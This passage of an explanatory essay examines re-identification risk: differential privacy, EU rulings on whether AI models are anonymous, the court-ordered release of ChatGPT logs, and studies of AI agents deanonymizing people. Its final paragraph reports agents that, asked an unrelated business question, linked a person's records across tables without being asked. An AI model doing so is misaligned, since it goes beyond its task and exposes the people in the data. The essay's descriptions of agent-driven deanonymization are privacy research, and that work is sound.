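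The guarantee covers one record at a time. If the woman's number appears in ten records, an ε of 1 per record becomes an ε of roughly 10 for all ten together, and the ceiling is again about 2.2%. Developers who want to protect a person therefore have to find the repetitions or treat all of that person's text as one record.

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing general conclusions. If a model learns that a visible trait often accompanies a genetic disease, anyone can apply that to a person with the trait, even if the developer never had that person's record. Shokri and colleagues argued that no developer of a useful model can prevent this, so they focused on what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. In its draft, the EDPB similarly suggests comparing results computed with and without a person's records. If an inference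 works equally well either way, it comes from the population and does not make the result that person's data.

To train a model this way, developers limit how far any single example can move the parameters and then add random noise. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their small model with a planted secret and could not extract the secret at any setting, even with ε at a billion, where the inequality provides no meaningful guarantee. Protection against a particular attack can therefore be much stronger than the formal guarantee.

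They reported only 10% more prediction error, but that was with ε set to a billion. At ε = 1.21, which gives a meaningful privacy guarantee, the error measure rose from 1.17 to 1.59, or about 36%. Training also took 10 to 100 times as long. Those figures come from early software and a model with about 600,000 parameters, so they are a poor guide to how this method would affect the accuracy and training time of a large language model in 2026.

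### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that relates to them if someone can identify them by reasonable means. It does not cover anonymous information, so if a model counts as anonymous, people whose data went into it cannot use the GDPR to have the model corrected or their details erased from it.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, a regional German regulator, argued that language models store no personal data. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) explains that a model splits text into fragments called tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model's parameters capture only how such fragments tend to follow one another. On this view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model, and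 a company may lawfully use a model that its developer trained unlawfully.

The authority's argument that fragments mean nothing on their own is weak, because the same is true of single letters in the AOL file. Fragments have meaning if someone can recover their order, and a model that can reproduce a book nearly word for word has kept enough of the order. The authority's other argument is better. European case law counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. The authority observed that extraction takes expertise, and that an outsider needs the training data, which developers seldom publish, to tell a memorized detail from an invented one. That is true for a stranger, but a former partner could recognise a real address without the data.

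Five months later the EDPB rejected a general exemption in response to questions from the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved. The EDPB accepted that models usually contain parameters instead of records that an outsider could isolate or link, but it did not think this was enough to make them anonymous.

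Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used, so a low average risk is not enough. The 2026 draft is equally strict about datasets, since a technique counts as successful even if it identifies only one person. The 0.0004% argument from the Netflix dispute would therefore fail under this standard, even with the right denominator. However, the outsider must have reasonable confidence in the result. In one of the draft's examples, a method correctly infers one employee's salary, but the EDPB does not count this as identification because nobody can tell which of the method's answers is correct.

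Courts have split on a related question in copyright law, whether a model stores copies of the works it was trained on. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) compares two rulings from November 2025. A Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine songs, both in its chatbot's answers and inside the model, which the court compared to an MP3 file. A week earlier, in a case against the image-generator company Stability AI, the English High Court had held that the model's parameters stored no copies of the works used in training. The law firm preferred the English reasoning and Hamburg's. Neither ruling settles the privacy question, because a model could reveal someone's diagnosis without copying anyone's text.

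The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 would update regulators' advice from 2014. Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from it. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis. Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them, so a model might be anonymous for a customer but not for a developer that still has the training data. Contracts count for less than they did in the American test of 2012. The EDPB would not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one, so terms of use that forbid extraction would not be enough to make a model anonymous. Public consultation ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

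In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the EU's definition of personal data, partly to deal with records in which a code replaces the name, as in the AOL file. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that the member states' draft of February 2026 dropped the change. In October the member states agreed to argue for keeping the existing definition when they negotiate the final law, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

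## Chatbot conversations and re-identification by AI

The conversations that chatbot companies store are the closest present counterpart to AOL's search logs. People write to a chatbot in their own words, often for months, and their account links one conversation to the next. A company can train later models on these conversations, and those models may memorize parts of them. It can also share the conversations with outsiders after removing the names.

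People may reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine because the chatbot asks questions. In an example from Ko and colleagues, the search query "knee pain" reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may then mention the place, the date and the sport. Together, these details can narrow down who the user might be, as Thelma Arnold's searches did for her.

OpenAI holds tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that it always de-identifies them before analysing their content. For a study of how people use ChatGPT, it de-identified 1 million messages and did not let the researchers read them. Narayanan and Shmatikov had seen a modest role for de-identification in this kind of internal work. The court case concerned the riskier use of giving conversations to OpenAI's opponents.

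### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times, other news organisations and a group of authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles and whether its answers competed with them. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organisations asked the court for 120 million, but later accepted OpenAI's number. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) described the sample as random consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with no business accounts.

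In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations wanted all of it, while OpenAI wanted to search it and produce only the conversations relevant to their claims. In an *Order* dated November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the news organisations. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why two protections were inadequate: its own "exhaustive de-identification" of the conversations and a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with evidence.

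A week later, the technology site Techdirt criticized both protections in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*. Citing AOL, Netflix and New York taxi records, it argued that outsiders can re-identify much of almost any large "anonymized" dataset. It expected chat logs to be worse because people tell ChatGPT so much. The Washington Post had just examined 47,000 conversations, many of which users had accidentally made public, and found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers. Techdirt also estimated that at least 100 lawyers would have access to OpenAI's sample, and thought some of it might leak.

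Techdirt overstated the order's scope when it wrote that the order covered the conversations of 20 million users. The order covers 20 million conversations, and one user may have written several. The email addresses and phone numbers came from chats that nobody had de-identified, so they are evidence of how much OpenAI's software had to find and remove. A better example of the re-identification risk was a woman's request for help with a complaint about her husband's threats. The Post had removed the names, but anyone who knew the couple might have recognised them from what was left.

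When the judge ordered the logs "in whole" and de-identified, she meant the whole sample rather than a selection from it, so the order did not contradict itself as Techdirt thought. OpenAI was removing identifying details from the text of the conversations, whereas AOL had left its users' queries unedited.

OpenAI cited the AOL case in its objection of December 10, 2025, to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In a footnote, it referred to Ohm's article and noted that two of the Times's own reporters had identified an AOL user. Its main argument concerned the limits of the software, which removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers but was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, source code or trading strategies. Wang had let the Times withhold its own chatbot logs, about which the newspaper had raised similar concerns.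 OpenAI argued that users with no part in the lawsuit deserved at least as much protection.

OpenAI also proposed an alternative, in which it would search the sample for conversations related to the news organisations' content, using keywords and strings of words shared with the articles, and hand those over. The news organisations and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were related, which would be 200 to 1,200 in the sample. For the rest, OpenAI would provide the output of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, so that nobody would have to read them. In a letter of November 12, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

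Wang refused to reconsider on December 3, and Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Stein found cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and keeping them under the protective order to be sufficient safeguards together. He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method. Conversations that copied nothing could still matter, because OpenAI's fair-use defence, which permits some unlicensed copying, depends partly on how people use ChatGPT in general.

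OpenAI later relied on the full sample itself. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company said in its brief of October 23, 2026, that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats. If that is right, almost none of the conversations contained the copying that the news organisations were looking for. But showing that copying is rare also requires the other conversations, and opponents who had received only the matches could not have checked the search. Microsoft, another defendant, made a similar argument from 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Abu-Fadel reported in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026) that 59,545 of them shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content.

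The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI preserved and searched its records properly. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejected the accusations (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). On November 2 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

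### Public release and restricted disclosure

The AOL and Netflix cases are good evidence against relying on de-identification alone, but the court did not do that. Anyone could download AOL's file, whereas OpenAI said that the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see its logs. A court can punish them if they break a protective order. Their job is to study how ChatGPT uses news, so they have little reason to identify its users.

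Restricted disclosure was also one of the remedies from the earlier cases. It appears in Netflix's promises to the FTC and in Cavoukian and Castro's concession about legal agreements. Techdirt's precedents are therefore a better argument for strictly controlling the logs than for withholding them altogether.

The sampling also makes re-identification harder, probably by more than either side acknowledged. The reporters could find Arnold because AOL had kept each user's searches together. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 20 billion conversations, of which one user had written 500. A random sample of 20 million would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them and a 9% chance of including two or more. Most of one person's chats would be missing from such a sample, which weakens Techdirt's argument that 20 million records would make it "exponentially easier" to connect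 information across chats. However, a single long conversation can still contain many clues to the user's identity.

The AOL and Netflix cases become much more relevant if the logs leak. A protective order does little against a thief, so users would then depend on de-identification, as AOL's users did. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of a leak, but it presumably grows with the number of people who have access to the logs.

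Neither case resolves OpenAI's objection that disclosure is itself an intrusion. A lawyer who reads a stranger's account of an illness learns something private even without learning the stranger's name. The World Privacy Forum made a similar argument about AOL in 2006. OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals ruling on wiretapped calls, which held that a protective order was not enough because it "would not stop the initial disclosure".

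Stein distinguished that case because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (quoted in Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The difference is real but limited, because AOL's members had also typed their searches voluntarily, and few people would say that they had agreed to publication. OpenAI's alternative would have spared most users the intrusion, but the news organisations would have had to trust searches run by OpenAI, their opponent.

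### Repeating the old attacks with AI agents

In 2006, the effort needed to identify people in the released data also helped protect them. Someone had to devise a method for matching Netflix's ratings to other data, or follow up the clues in AOL's search logs by hand. Ko and colleagues tested how much of that work AI agents could do.

The Netflix test used three random samples of 1,000 subscribers each from the original file. The agent received a few of one subscriber's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates up to 21 days off, and had to pick the matching record. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for versions of the 2008 method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was correct 53% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method scored at least 97%.

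The agents had only general instructions in plain English, so GPT-5's result is good evidence that the attack no longer requires a specially designed algorithm. But the test was easier than the original because the pool was about one 480th the size of Netflix's file and always contained the right record, so the agent never had to recognise that the subscriber was missing. The agents also only matched records and did not attach names to them.

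In the AOL test, the researchers did try to name people. They first removed histories in which users appeared to have identified themselves, then picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers counted the 10 that they could corroborate from public evidence. They had chosen these histories for their clues, so 10 out of 40 can't be taken as the success rate for the whole AOL file. They also did not report asking the people concerned to confirm the matches, as the Times reporters had asked Arnold. Even so, the test produced 10 plausible identifications from evidence that still existed two decades later, whereas the public had learned of only one in 2006.

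Ko and colleagues then tested ChatGPT logs from their own research group. They selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to an agent at once. The agent correctly named one person, which the researchers could confirm because the logs came from at most 12 people. Most of the other conversations narrowed the search only to a broad group. This test is the nearest published counterpart to OpenAI's de-identified sample, though it is very small. It shows that masking can fail, but not how many of the 20 million conversations are traceable.

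### Interviews and online accounts

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, that an AI system had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and used AI agents to link six of them to particular publications. Some of these publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author. Others may have narrowed the search only to a group of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

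Li checked the matches by hand and judged them very likely correct. Ko and colleagues also counted six in the same set, but could not tell whether these were the same people Li had found. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the interviewees in 33 of the interviews. They judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, and the agent refused or gave no answer in the other 22 cases. They cautioned that nobody could fully verify their count or Li's.

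Li notified Anthropic the day after the release and asked it to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", and changed the dataset's description to make the consent clearer. By January 8, 2026, it had done nothing further.

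Anthropic's position is stronger than AOL's if participants understood what they had agreed to, since AOL never asked its members. But to understand, participants had to recognise which details would identify them while an AI interviewer asked for more detail. Li also pointed out that the script for a different group, the general workforce, had promised that answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

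Lermen and colleagues ran bigger tests on online accounts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly. That success rate is probably too high for truly pseudonymous accounts, because people who link an account to their real name are likely to reveal more in their posts than people who are trying to hide.

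In a second experiment, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the system set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the users, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The gap is partly due to the older method being designed for tables of ratings, which meant the researchers had to turn people's careers into a list of 332 attributes before they could use it. The comparison is more useful for showing that AI has extended this kind of matching to ordinary prose than for measuring how much better AI is at the original task.

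A test on film discussions was closer to the Netflix case. The researchers split each Reddit user's posts into those from a general film forum and those from several specialist ones, then tried to match the two sets. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

All three papers used models from 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. Cost still limits re-identification attempts on a whole dataset, since trying all 20 million ChatGPT conversations at 50 cents each would cost $10 million. But 50 cents per conversation would not deter someone interested in a few revealing ones.

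People who use AI agents to analyse de-identified records may also receive identities they did not ask for. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small invented tables, one with identities and one without, and asked an ordinary business question that did not require identifying anyone. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 46 of 60 cases (77%) and GPT-5 in 8. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate to 7% and GPT-5's to zero, though both did the assigned task slightly worse. Consultants who use AI agents to study chat logs could therefore expose someone by accident, and a rule against deliberate re-identification would not prevent it unless the agents were also told to protect privacy.
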